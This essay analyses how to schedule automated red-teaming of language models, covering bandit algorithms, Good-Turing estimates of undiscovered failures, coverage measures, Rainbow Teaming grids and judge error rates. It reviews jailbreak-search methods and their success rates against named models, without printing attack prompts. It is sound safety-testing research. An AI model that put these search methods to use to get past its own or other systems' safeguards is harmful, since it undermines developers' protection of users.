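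*Put CASH on Bandits* (Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger, 2025) introduces MaxUCB, an algorithm for bounded rewards, and uses it to choose and tune machine-learning models. Its index for an arm is the arm's highest reward so far plus an exploration bonus of (c·ln t / n)², where t is the total number of pulls, n is the number of pulls of that arm and c sets the amount of exploration. Doubling n cuts the bonus to a quarter, so MaxUCB soon stops exploring an arm. This works for model tuning because many configurations of a good model come close to its best performance.

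MaxUCB is poorly suited to finding rare severe failures. With severity rescaled from 0 to 1 and c = 0.5, it would give B only about 4 of the first 100 pulls, which have an 8% chance of producing the 9. The analysis of MaxUCB also assumes continuous rewards, and a severity scale usually has only a few grades.

A simpler option is to count only rewards above a threshold. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) shows that for heavy-tailed rewards, a high enough threshold turns the problem into an ordinary bandit with the same best arm. A red-teaming tool could give 1 for a severity of 8 or more and 0 otherwise. A would then earn nothing, and B would earn an average of 0.02 per pull. But B's first reward would take 50 pulls on average, and until then the rewards give no basis for choosing B over A. The first bandit for fuzzing had the same problem with unique bugs.

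### Counting new failures

Before a release, a developer usually wants to find as many different problems as possible. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, study this problem for power grids, where operators may have only minutes to find the dangerous events among more than 100,000 possible ones. They can draw candidates from several random generators and have to decide which one to use next. In red-teaming, each generator is an attack family and each dangerous event is a failure of the target. The aim is to maximize

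F(t) = the number of distinct failures found in t pulls

so finding the same failure again earns nothing.

The value of the next pull of arm a is the arm's missing mass, the probability that the pull reveals a failure not yet seen:

R_a = the sum of P_a(x) over all failures x not yet found

where P_a(x) is the probability that a pull of arm a produces failure x. EcoFuzz used a rule of thumb for the same quantity, but I. J. Good and Alan Turing had already found a better estimate during their work on the German Enigma cipher. It uses the failures that have come up exactly once:

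estimated R_a = (number of failures seen exactly once) / (number of pulls of a)

This works because a failure with probability p comes up exactly once in n pulls with probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p·(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the failure's expected contribution to the missing mass after n − 1 pulls. Summed over all failures, the estimate therefore equals, on average, the missing mass one pull earlier. It overstates the current missing mass by at most 1/n on average.

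A single estimate can still be too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 draws, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true missing mass averaged 0.277, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples. They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but this holds only for its average.

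Bubeck and colleagues build a scheduler called Good-UCB on this estimate. It works like UCB1, but with the estimated missing mass in place of the average reward:

index of a = (estimated R_a) + C·√(ln(4t) / n_a)

Here n_a is the number of pulls of arm a, and C sets the size of the exploration bonus. A failure counts towards an arm's estimate only if that arm has produced it exactly once and no other arm has produced it.

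Suppose two families have each had 100 pulls. A succeeded 60 times but produced only 3 different failures, each more than once. B succeeded 15 times, spread at random over about 200 possible failures. On average, about 14 of B's failures will have come up exactly once.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Estimated missing mass | 0 | 0.14 |
| Good-UCB index with C = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

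A scheduler rewarded for any success pulls A, while Good-UCB pulls B. If A has no other failures, another 200 pulls of A find nothing new, but 200 pulls of B find about 26 new failures.

The choice of C determines how soon Good-UCB tries A again. With C = 0.5, the value that Bubeck and colleagues use in their main simulations, B would get about 600 more pulls first. With C at about 4.2, the value in one of their proofs, B would get about 30. That value is so large because the guaranteed margin of error is wide, at plus or minus 0.5 (more than three times B's estimate) for 100 pulls and 95% confidence. In a harder simulation they set C to 0.1 and 0.02, and they suggest a smaller C when the missing mass is small.

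### Why a poor early choice costs less

Bubeck and colleagues compare Good-UCB with an oracle that knows every arm's missing mass and always pulls the arm with the most. Over t pulls of K arms, they prove that Good-UCB finds on average at most

17·√(K·t·ln t) + 20·√(K·t) + K + K·ln(t/K)

fewer failures than the oracle. With four arms, this is more than the number of pulls until t reaches about 22,000, so the bound is no help for a campaign of a few thousand attacks.

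The bound also keeps growing, although the real shortfall eventually shrinks to zero. In a search for new failures, the scheduler can still find the ones it passed over, whereas in an ordinary bandit it can never recover the reward lost by pulling an inferior arm.

Suppose the scheduler spends its first pull on an arm with no failures, when the best arm has a 14% chance of revealing a new one. It can then make the same choices as the oracle, one pull late, and miss only the oracle's last pull. If the chance of a new failure has fallen to 3% by that pull, the scheduler finds about 0.03 fewer failures on average. If the first pull goes instead to a second-best arm that the oracle would have used later anyway, the scheduler may find as many failures as the oracle.

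Bubeck and colleagues call this the restoring property, meaning that after a poor choice the scheduler has better opportunities left than the oracle does. It also limits how much any scheduler can help. With a very small budget even the oracle finds few failures, and with a very large one any reasonable scheduler finds nearly all of them.

They therefore also study the waiting time, the number of pulls needed to bring every arm's missing mass down to a threshold λ. With high probability, Good-UCB's waiting time is at most the optimal waiting time for a slightly lower threshold, plus an extra term. When λ is 0.01, the extra term is millions of pulls, so this guarantee also applies only to very long campaigns.

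Both results assume that no two arms can produce the same failure. Without this assumption, even the oracle's rule may not be the best. Suppose a tester has two pulls and three arms. Arm 1 always produces failure x. Arm 2 produces x or y, each with probability 0.4, and arm 3 produces x or z with the same probabilities. The oracle pulls arm 1 and then one of the others, and finds 1.40 distinct failures on average. Pulling arms 2 and 3 finds 1.44, because either may also produce x.

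Attack families probably overlap often, since many share the same building blocks. Good-UCB can still run when they overlap, but its guarantees no longer hold. In a simulation with five overlapping arms, where the items to find were prime numbers, it stayed ahead of round robin throughout, though well behind the oracle.

### How much a good schedule saves

Bubeck and colleagues also calculate the waiting time for a simplified case. Each arm has N equally likely outputs, of which a share q are failures, and no two arms have a failure in common. When Q failures remain, finding the next one takes N/Q pulls on average. Going from Q remaining failures to L therefore takes N·(1/Q + … + 1/(L + 1)) pulls, or about N·ln(Q/L). For large N, the waiting times are

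optimum: N × the sum of ln(q/λ) over all arms with q above λ

round robin: N × K × ln(q₁/λ)

where q₁ is the largest share. Round robin has to continue until the richest arm reaches the threshold, and it gives all the other arms just as many pulls. The table shows the result for four arms with N = 1,000 and a threshold of 0.01.

| Share of outputs that are failures | Pulls under the optimum | Pulls under round robin |
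|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2,996 | 2,996 |
| 0.05 | 1,609 | 2,996 |
| 0.02 | 693 | 2,996 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2,996 |
| Total | 5,298 | 11,983 |

The optimum takes about 5.3 pulls per possible output and round robin about 12.0. Good-UCB matches the optimum in the limit as N grows.

The advantage is smaller when measured by the number of failures found. The four arms have 280 failures in total. With 5,298 pulls, the optimum finds 240 of them and round robin about 206. The optimum therefore finds only 17% more in the same time, even though it reaches 240 in less than half the time round robin needs. A scheduler that always pulls the arm with the highest success rate finds about 199, fewer than round robin. For a tester who wants different failures, the choice of reward may therefore matter more than how sophisticated the scheduler is.

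These figures hold only if every failure within an arm is equally likely. If some failures are much rarer than others, the last ones take far longer to find.

### When are two failures the same?

To use Good-UCB, a red team must be able to tell whether a harmful reply is a new failure or another instance of an old one. Fuzzers have a similar problem because one bug can cause thousands of crashes. They commonly group crashes by the call stack, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. This is rough because one bug can produce different call stacks and two bugs can produce the same one. But developers can settle a doubtful case by fixing the bug and checking which crashes disappear.

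Harmful replies have no call stack to group them by, but a tester can group them by behavior (what harmful thing the target did), by mechanism (which weakness the attack used) or by embedding (how similar the texts are in meaning). Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, also propose a version of the developer's test for crashes, in which a failure counts as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it. This is probably the most useful definition for a developer, but it requires judging what each fix would cover, and the effects of retraining a model are less predictable than those of correcting a line of code.

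Li and colleagues tried two ways of grouping failures in the same recordings of coding agents, which included 738 sessions with a failure. Clustering the embeddings of short descriptions of the failures gave 538 kinds. Having a language model group together failures that the same fix would prevent gave 451.

The choice of reward can change which arm looks best. Suppose C and D have each succeeded 12 times in 100 pulls. C used the same trick for 12 different harmful requests. D got the target to help with the same request 12 times, using six weaknesses once each and three twice each. The table shows the estimated missing mass.

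| Grouping | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply counts as a different failure | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| By behavior | 0.12 | 0 |
| By mechanism | 0 | 0.06 |

An embedding could favor either C or D, depending on whether it is applied to the replies or the prompts. C's replies cover different subjects and would probably be far apart, while its prompts would be close together. The reverse would be true of D.

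If every harmful reply counts as a different failure, the estimated missing mass equals the success rate. In the earlier example, counting each new wording as a new failure would give an estimate of 0.60 for A and 0.15 for B, and Good-UCB would pull A. If all harmful replies count as the same failure, the estimate falls to zero for every arm after the second success. Testers should therefore decide how to group replies before the campaign and report the grouping with the results.

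### Rewarding variety

Another approach avoids deciding whether two failures are the same and rewards attacks for being unlike earlier ones. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used it to train an attacker. They noticed that an attacker with a reward only for success finds a few prompts that work and keeps repeating them. Their reward adds up four terms:

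1. The toxicity of the target's reply, as scored by a classifier.
2. A penalty for prompts that stray too far from ordinary language.
3. A bonus for randomness in the attacker's choices.
4. A bonus for novelty, which is larger when the prompt shares fewer word sequences with earlier prompts and when its embedding is less similar to theirs.

Training with a novelty bonus produced more varied prompts than training on success alone, and they were at least as effective. Raising the attacker's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, increased variety much less. The method also found 196 prompts that led a safety-trained Llama 2 model to give replies the classifier scored as toxic. But some of the replies printed in the paper are absurd rather than toxic, so a novelty bonus can also reward false alarms.

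A scheduler that adds novelty to success in this way can favor an attack family that never succeeds. Suppose the tester scores novelty from 0 to 1 and gives it a weight of 0.5. A family that never succeeds but has an average novelty of 0.9 earns an average of 0.45 per pull, while one that succeeds 30% of the time with an average novelty of 0.2 earns 0.40. Giving the bonus only to successful attacks fixes this, but leaves the scheduler with nothing to learn from while every attack fails. Hong and colleagues also warn that novelty can dominate the reward if the weight isn't tuned.

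Padmakumar and colleagues found that a bonus for variety slightly lowered their attacker's success rate on familiar goals but raised it on unfamiliar ones. An attacker that has learned only a few tricks probably adapts less well to a new goal.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three training runs without such a bonus. In each, a 14-billion-parameter attacker, rewarded only for success, trained against a smaller defender that was also learning. By the end, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58% to 85% of the test behaviors, up from 4% or less. The average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same behavior fell to about 62% of its original value.

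Part of that drop may come from longer prompts, which tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the distance fell to about 70%. A companion study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found that updating the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

The distance between embeddings also does not reflect large differences between Tava's runs. It fell by almost the same amount in all three, but the hypothetical framing family accounted for 79% of the successful attacks at the end of one run and only 32% at the end of another, where three other families had 17% to 30% each. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) raises the same objection, that embedding-based rewards need not produce variety in the style of attack or the category of risk.

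A tester can reward that kind of variety by giving a reward of 1 for the first success in each combination of attack family and risk category. This is the new-failure reward with a fixed list of kinds of failure, so Good-UCB can use it without changes. It also satisfies the no-overlap assumption, because two families cannot produce the same combination. But if one weakness in the target lets five families through, it counts as five failures in every category where all five succeed.

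## Why code coverage has no direct counterpart in a language model

A fuzzer gets its coverage map from the program it tests, but red-teamers have to devise their own map of what to test, such as a grid of attack families and risk categories. The grid works a little like a coverage map, since a scheduler can earn a reward for reaching a new part of it. Fuzzing schedulers get most of their feedback from coverage, so a red-teaming tool that copies them needs a substitute.

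### The argument for rewarding coverage

The argument has four premises:

1. Code that never runs can't reveal its bugs.
2. New coverage is cheap to observe. The fuzzer reads it from the map after every run, and nobody has to judge the program's output.
3. The map is finite and its units are meaningful. An edge usually corresponds to a decision that a programmer wrote, and a developer can look up the line.
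4. The fuzzer can keep an input that makes partial progress and build on it, even if the input triggers no bug.

Schedulers also rely on the assumption that past coverage is correlated with future coverage, which Nikolić and Jain call a widely used hypothesis in fuzzing. Without that correlation, a seed's or a program's record would not help a bandit decide what to fuzz next.

### Every prompt runs the same code

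A language model processes a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every token passes through every layer, and each layer multiplies all tokens by the same weight matrices. The model therefore performs essentially the same operations on every prompt, although the numbers differ and a longer prompt repeats the operations more often.

A language model produces refusals and harmful replies through the same multiplications, so refusing is not a separate branch either. An ordinary program might have a line that checks for dangerous requests, and a fuzzer could detect that no input had ever got past it.

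Execution coverage therefore levels off almost at once. The software that runs the model has some branches of its own, such as those for very long prompts, and a fuzzer might find crashes there, but coverage would not reward it for getting closer to a harmful reply. The first premise is still true of a language model, but it rules nothing out, because one prompt has already run nearly all the code.

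Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, so a tester with access to the model could record which ones ran. But developers usually train these models to spread tokens across the subnetworks, so a modest number of ordinary prompts would probably reach them all.

Coverage is more useful for the software around the model. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out that developers increasingly combine models with tools, retrieval and outside services. That software has ordinary branches, so a coverage map could show that no test led an agent to use its email tool, though not which emails the agent would write.

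### What a refusal hides

Code coverage can distinguish an input that passes two of a program's three checks from one that passes none, because the two leave different execution traces. A language model's refusals usually look alike, so a tester usually can't tell from them which prompts came close to getting the model to comply.

This can make a search far longer. Suppose an attack works only if it has three properties, and a random rewrite has a 1% chance of adding each one. A tester who could see each property appear and kept each one would need about 180 rewrites on average. A tester who sees only refusals until all three are present would need about a million, because all three would have to appear in the same rewrite.

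A judge that grades replies can recover some of this information when the target partly complies, for example by giving an outline without the details, but not when the replies don't vary. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) ran an evolutionary search that scored refusals 0, ambiguous replies 0.4 and compliance up to 1. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score for every strategy was 0.4, because the model acknowledged the scenario and steered away from it. No attack looked better than any other, so the search had no direction in which to improve. A finer judge might have found differences, since this one only looked for typical refusal phrases.

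An attacker can also raise a graded score without making the replies more harmful. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) tried ranking replies by the probability of being unsafe that a classifier, Llama Guard, gave them. The resulting attacks did better than those from the paper's standard method according to Llama Guard, but worse according to GPT-4. Many scores also reached the maximum of 1, which left the search little room to improve. The standard method has no maximum because it asks a language model which of two replies is more harmful.

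Token probabilities can reveal progress that sampled replies don't show. Suppose rewriting a prompt raises the chance of compliance from 0.01% to 1%. Ten sampled replies would still all be refusals about 90% of the time, but a tester who could read the probability that the reply opens with agreement might see the hundredfold increase immediately. However, many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, and a reply that opens with agreement can still turn into a refusal. The probabilities are also harder to use with models that reason at length before answering, because the opening words then depend on the reasoning.

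### Neuron coverage

A network has few branches to record, but it does have neurons, units whose output, or activation, depends on the input. Neuron coverage counts how many of them the tests have activated:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one input) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold t. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool. Later researchers proposed finer measures, mostly for image classifiers. One divides each neuron's range of activations into intervals and counts how many the tests have reached. Another counts neurons that a test pushes outside the range seen on the training data. Critics found that some of these measures correlated too weakly with model quality to be a good guide.

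Ren and his co-authors tested seven coverage measures on language models, mostly small or old ones. With the threshold t at 0.25, 5,000 ordinary inputs covered 97% of the neurons in Llama 2 and all of those in BERT, so almost no neurons were left to cover. With t at 0.75, the same inputs covered 37% in Llama 2 and 83% in BERT. A program's edges exist whether or not anyone tests it, but nothing about a network determines which threshold is right.

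The team then altered the inputs in two ways, one that made the model's answer wrong and one that left it right. Adding the failing inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more on average than adding the harmless ones. The gap was wider in some settings, such as on models of the same general type as Llama with t at 0.75, where the failing inputs added 4.1 percentage points and the harmless ones 1.9. One newer measure fell when the team added failing inputs, which can't happen with edge coverage.

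Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for classification errors. The search kept any altered input that raised coverage and altered it again.

| Measure guiding the search | Errors per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neurons above the threshold | 1,604 |
| Neurons above their training maximum | 1,801 |
| Neurons outside their training range | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

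The 29% gain from all three together is too large to dismiss as noise. But the unguided search appears to have altered only the original inputs, while the guided searches could alter the same input several times. A heavily altered sentence is more likely to confuse a classifier, regardless of why the search kept it. A fair control would keep the same number of altered inputs, chosen at random. The errors are also wrong labels, which are a different kind of failure from harmful replies.

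Jailbreaks are closer to what a red-teamer wants to find. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 attacks. A good coverage measure should increase with the attacks but not with the paraphrases. The table shows the average increase in coverage in the attention layers of four models.

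| Measure | Added paraphrases | Added attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a threshold | 3% | 15% |
| Neurons among the ten most active in their layer | 8% | 17% |
| Clusters of similar layer outputs | 24% | 46% |
| Patterns of the most active neuron in each layer | 33% | 33% |

The last measure has the opposite problem to a low threshold. The 1,500 questions produced nearly 1,500 patterns, and almost every paraphrase added another. A scheduler rewarded for new patterns would be rewarded for nearly any prompt.

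The first two measures do better, but they may reflect strange wording. Two of the four models had no safety training, so they had no trained refusals for an attack to overcome. Attacks still raised threshold coverage by 24% on one of them, compared with 19% on the safety-trained Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attacks' unusual templates and instructions may explain the increase in models without safety training. They also took these measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model replied. Adding harmless prompts of similar length and oddity would have been a better test than adding paraphrases.

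Their most direct evidence for using coverage as a guide comes from a small trial on Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rewrote five jailbreak prompts, ten times each, over five rounds. One version built next on the rewrite that raised coverage most, and the other on a rewrite chosen at random. By the fifth round, the guided version had 32 successes and the random one had 12.

However, the guided version was already ahead by 6 to 2 after the first round. If both versions started from the same five prompts, coverage had not yet influenced anything, so this lead was luck. The later rounds may still reflect a real benefit, but with only five starting prompts, one or two good lines of descent could account for much of the difference. The trial also didn't measure whether the successes differed from one another.

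### Novelty in embedding space

A tester without access to the model's neurons can measure how far each prompt's embedding lies from those of earlier prompts. This takes little compute and works on any target. The best evidence for it comes from Hong and colleagues, who used a novelty bonus to train an attacker. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the attacker with the bonus drew more toxic replies than attackers without it, at every level of toxicity the team checked. Another method, which rewards variety in the target's replies, produced less varied prompts.

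This supports using novelty to help train an attacker when a classifier judges success. It is weaker evidence for using novelty in place of coverage. An embedding space has no list of places to visit, so a tester can't work out what share of it remains unvisited. Any change of subject also counts as progress, even if the target never fails.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) avoids this by reporting the success rate along with the number of "unique attacks", which are clusters of successful attacks with similar embeddings. But the count depends on how similar two attacks must be to share a cluster, so it has the same weakness as other ways of grouping failures.

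### Interpretable features

Single neurons may be the wrong unit. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can name, such as medical advice or a fictional setting. A map of features would have meaningful units, and because it would come from the model, it might include things the tester hadn't thought of.

In their clustering experiment, Zhou and colleagues recorded the internal state of Llama 2 7B as it processed ordinary questions, harmful requests that it should refuse, and harmful requests with an attack attached. The two kinds of harmful request fell into the same cluster in an early layer but had separated by the last layer. The internal state therefore seems to contain information about how the model will respond to a request, which could help a tester detect progress even when the model still refuses.

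But the clusters did not generalize well to new prompts. A detector that used them to identify attacks on Llama 2 labelled all 817 harmless questions from another dataset as attacks. A search aimed at the attack cluster could easily find more such harmless questions.

Feature coverage would also have the same scaling problem as neuron coverage. A harmless story set in a hospital might activate the features for both medicine and fiction, so a varied set of harmless prompts could cover most single features. Failures may depend on combinations of features, but 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, far more than any campaign could test. To show that feature coverage helps, a researcher would have to compare it with a search that keeps the same number of prompts without using the features.

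### Grids of risk category and attack style

The most developed substitute is a grid that the tester defines in advance. Rainbow Teaming, the tool from the paper of the same name, uses ten risk categories and ten attack styles, which give 100 cells. Each cell holds one prompt. The tool works as follows:

1. Pick a random prompt from the grid.
2. Pick a cell to aim for, favoring cells whose current prompts score badly.
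3. Have a language model rewrite the prompt, first for the new risk category and then for the new style.
4. Discard the rewrite if it is too similar to the original.
5. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the reply with the one from the cell's current prompt. The prompt with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

The design comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that looks for a good solution in every cell of a grid. This design is appealing because a search for harmfulness alone can keep selecting one attack family, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. That paper groups attacks by their prompt text, without a fixed grid.

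Rainbow Teaming most resembles a fuzzer in how it builds on earlier inputs. An empty cell accepts any prompt, even one that fails, so weak attempts can serve as starting points. A trick that works for fraud may also work for hacking after a small change. When Samvelyan and colleagues wrote each prompt from scratch instead of reusing earlier ones, the success rate on Llama 2 fell. In a version that searched for trivia questions the target would get wrong, the same change lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.79 and the share of cells filled from 97% to 90%.

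It chooses cells in almost the opposite way to a bandit that collects successes. The paper describes a preference for low scores, which corresponds to a probability proportional to e^(−score/0.1). If 99 cells score 0.9 and one is stuck at 0.2, the stuck cell gets about 92% of the attempts. This is sensible if repeated attempts eventually succeed, but wasteful if the target resists that combination.

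On Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, about 92% of the prompts in Rainbow Teaming's final grids succeeded. The tool was also tested on a standard list of 100 harmful behaviors. According to Llama Guard, its 1,000 prompts succeeded on 41, while 2,000 prompts from PAIR, a method that refines one attack at a time, succeeded on 11. Under a stricter classifier, the counts were only 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming did better under both classifiers, but this doesn't show how much the grid helped, because the tool also had handwritten examples of each attack style. Results from the version that wrote prompts from scratch don't show this either, because that version also had a grid.

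A search can fill cells in a grid without finding an attack that works. Mitra used 216 cells, defined by strategy, text encoding and prompt length, and the search filled 36 of them (16.7%) on each of four models. Every strategy succeeded on one model and none succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the share of filled cells measured how much of the grid the search reached, not how vulnerable the model was.

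Counting only cells with a successful attack is better, but one trick can fill many of them. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned off Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording between prompts nearly doubled because the tool reused the same effective prompts across cells. The count can also miss weaknesses, because two different ones may belong in the same cell, where Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that scores well enough.

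Another result from Samvelyan and colleagues suggests that a full grid can miss many weaknesses. They ran the tool 15 times on Llama 2 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. After this training, the success rate of prompts from the other three runs fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the trained model still reached a 39% success rate. Training may have created some new weaknesses, but the 15 nearly full grids had probably missed many old ones.

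### Fewer and slower trials

Fuzzers can work with a poor guide because they run so many inputs. At the speed Luo and colleagues measured, T-Scheduler would run about 16 million inputs in two days. Nikolić and Jain searched for bugs in Ubuntu programs by running each of two fuzzers for three days on a single 30-core machine.

A Rainbow Teaming run also took about two days, on much more expensive hardware. Each of its 2,000 rounds needed two calls to the model that rewrites prompts, one to the target and four to the judge, or 14,000 in all. Each call handled a batch of 16 to 32 prompts, so the run tried at most 32,000 to 64,000 attacks. T-Scheduler would run roughly 250 to 500 times as many tests in the same time. A tester who pays a commercial service for each reply may be able to afford only a few hundred attacks.

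The slower pace makes the scheduler's computation time less important. T-Scheduler took about half a millisecond to schedule each input, which added up to 5% of the day. If a target takes five seconds to reply, a red-teaming scheduler could take half a second per choice, about 900 times as long as T-Scheduler, and slow the campaign by only 10%. Even measuring neuron coverage is practical at this pace, since the coverage-guided searches by Ren and colleagues took at most 0.8 seconds per input on models that generate text.

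But a scheduler also has far less evidence to learn from, which limits how detailed its map can be. If 300 attacks are spread evenly over a grid of 100 cells, each cell gets three. If all three fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate in that cell is below 63%. With ten attack families instead, each gets 30 attacks, and if all 30 fail, the upper bound falls to about 10%. A fine map therefore helps little in a small campaign unless the scheduler can share evidence between cells, as Zymet and colleagues' neural network does between similar attacks.

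### Coverage is an imperfect guide in software too

A defender of these substitutes can reply that code coverage is imperfect too. A fuzzer can run every line of a program and still miss a bug. For example, a line that divides a total by a count crashes only when the count is zero. Among the fuzzing schedulers, COE had the best coverage but didn't find the most bugs. Coverage is useful because it helps fuzzers find more bugs than they would without it, and a measure for language models would only need to help in the same way.

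This is a good reply, and it means that the lack of an exact counterpart proves little. A version of the first premise even holds for a grid, since a tester who never tries a combination of risk and style can't find the failures specific to it. But code coverage still has an advantage, because a program's map includes code that the tester has never thought about, so an empty entry can point to something unexpected. A grid contains only the categories its designer chose, so it has no empty cell for an unforeseen kind of failure. Neurons and interpretable features come from the model itself, but there is still little evidence that covering more of them leads testers to harmful replies.

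The most convincing test of a substitute for coverage would be to run the same attacker with and without it, on the same target and with the same number of calls. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* compares methods under equal query budgets, and criticizes evaluations that report success rates but pay too little attention to novelty and the range of categories. The version without the substitute should still keep and rewrite earlier prompts, but choose them at random. Otherwise, the benefit of building on earlier attempts will look like a benefit of the substitute.

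The researchers would then have to count distinct failures with a different measure from the one they rewarded, because a search rewarded for filling cells will fill more of them. They could train known weaknesses into a model and count how many each search finds, much as fuzzing researchers use programs with known bugs.

*Stable-GFlowNet* uses another test, which doesn't require deciding whether two failures are the same. It trains a model to resist the attacks from one method and then attacks that model with a different method. If the second method still succeeds often, it has probably found weaknesses that the first one missed.

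Such comparisons need many runs. Suppose a search finds an average of 20 distinct failures without the substitute and 24 with it, and the standard deviation between runs is 5. Researchers would need about 25 runs with the substitute and 25 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two days per run, testing one substitute on one target would take 100 days of computing, and the developer may not keep that version of the model in service that long.

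## Judge errors and what they do to a scheduler

A count of distinct failures is useful only if the failures are real. In fuzzing, testers can mostly assume they are, because the operating system stops a program that reads memory outside its own area, and testers can rerun the same input to confirm the crash.

A few failures of language models are nearly as easy to confirm. To test whether a model leaks its confidential instructions, *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* uses a fixed rule that checks the reply for exact matches with a collection of such instructions. *SynChain* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, so its judge can read a log of what the agent did. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 logs.

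Most harmful replies leave no such trace. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) points out that safety has no single correct answer to compare a reply with, so large evaluations depend almost entirely on language models as judges. The paper also found that judges mostly draw the same line between safe and unsafe, regardless of the policy in their instructions.

People also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it was false. The model complied, but the reply could hardly hurt anyone. Whether this is a success depends on the tester's definition. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and her co-authors reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

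Even with a clear definition, judges make mistakes. Mistakes that are equally common in every attack family only slow a scheduler down. If they are more common in some families, they can lead the scheduler to the wrong one. An attacker that learns from the judge's verdicts may also learn to produce these mistakes.

### The success rate a scheduler sees

Let p be the true success rate of an attack family. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of harmful replies that it records as harmful, and its false-positive rate f is the share of harmless replies that it records as harmful. A pull then produces a recorded success in one of two ways, and the observed success rate is

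q = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p

If s and f are the same for every family and s is larger than f, ranking families by q gives the same order as ranking them by p, but the gap between any two families is multiplied by s − f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, families that truly succeed 60% and 50% of the time have measured success rates of 58% and 50%.

Smaller gaps take more pulls to detect. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(s − f)². In this example, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 600 pulls per family instead of about 380, or 1.6 times as many. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, found the same factor in the regret of bandit algorithms. They studied users who randomly falsify some of their answers to protect their privacy, which leads to the same equation.

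The rule underestimates the pulls needed when successes are rare, because false positives then add a lot of noise to a small signal. With the same judge and true rates of 10% and 4%, the number of pulls per family rises from about 280 to about 890, a factor of 3.2.

### When errors differ between families

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful replies from each of two families, A and B, but is much more likely to flag a harmless reply from B than one from A.

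| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate p | 10% | 4% |
| Sensitivity s | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate f | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Observed success rate q | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| Share of recorded successes that are real | 83% | 20% |

A scheduler that uses only the judge's verdicts will come to favor B, although A is two and a half times as effective. Over 1,000 pulls each, A produces 90 real successes among 108 recorded ones, while B produces 36 among 180. B's false-positive rate here is 15%, but any rate above 7.5% would reverse the ranking.

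More pulls make the mistake more certain. After 100 pulls of each family, A still has about a 6% chance of being ahead, but after 1,000 it has almost none.

No scheduler can fix this from the verdicts alone. An observed rate of 18% for B fits a true rate of 4% with f = 0.15 and a true rate of 18% with f = 0.02 equally well. The best family is A in the first case and B in the second, but the verdicts are the same. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that if judge bias can differ between arms in unknown ways, then for any method that uses only the judge there are two situations it can't tell apart, and in at least one of them it picks the wrong arm at least half the time.

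### How much real judges vary

Early studies often counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. In 2024, the benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT each adopted a single trained judge so that results from different papers would be comparable. Papers that use the same judge share its errors, but its error rate can still differ between attack families.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies. They then had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles while keeping the content. A person's labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels almost perfectly, but the judges' results changed.

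| Judge | s and f, original replies | s and f, rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.88 and 0.22 | 0.64 and 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.30 and 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.96 and 0.12 | 0.98 and 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.06 |

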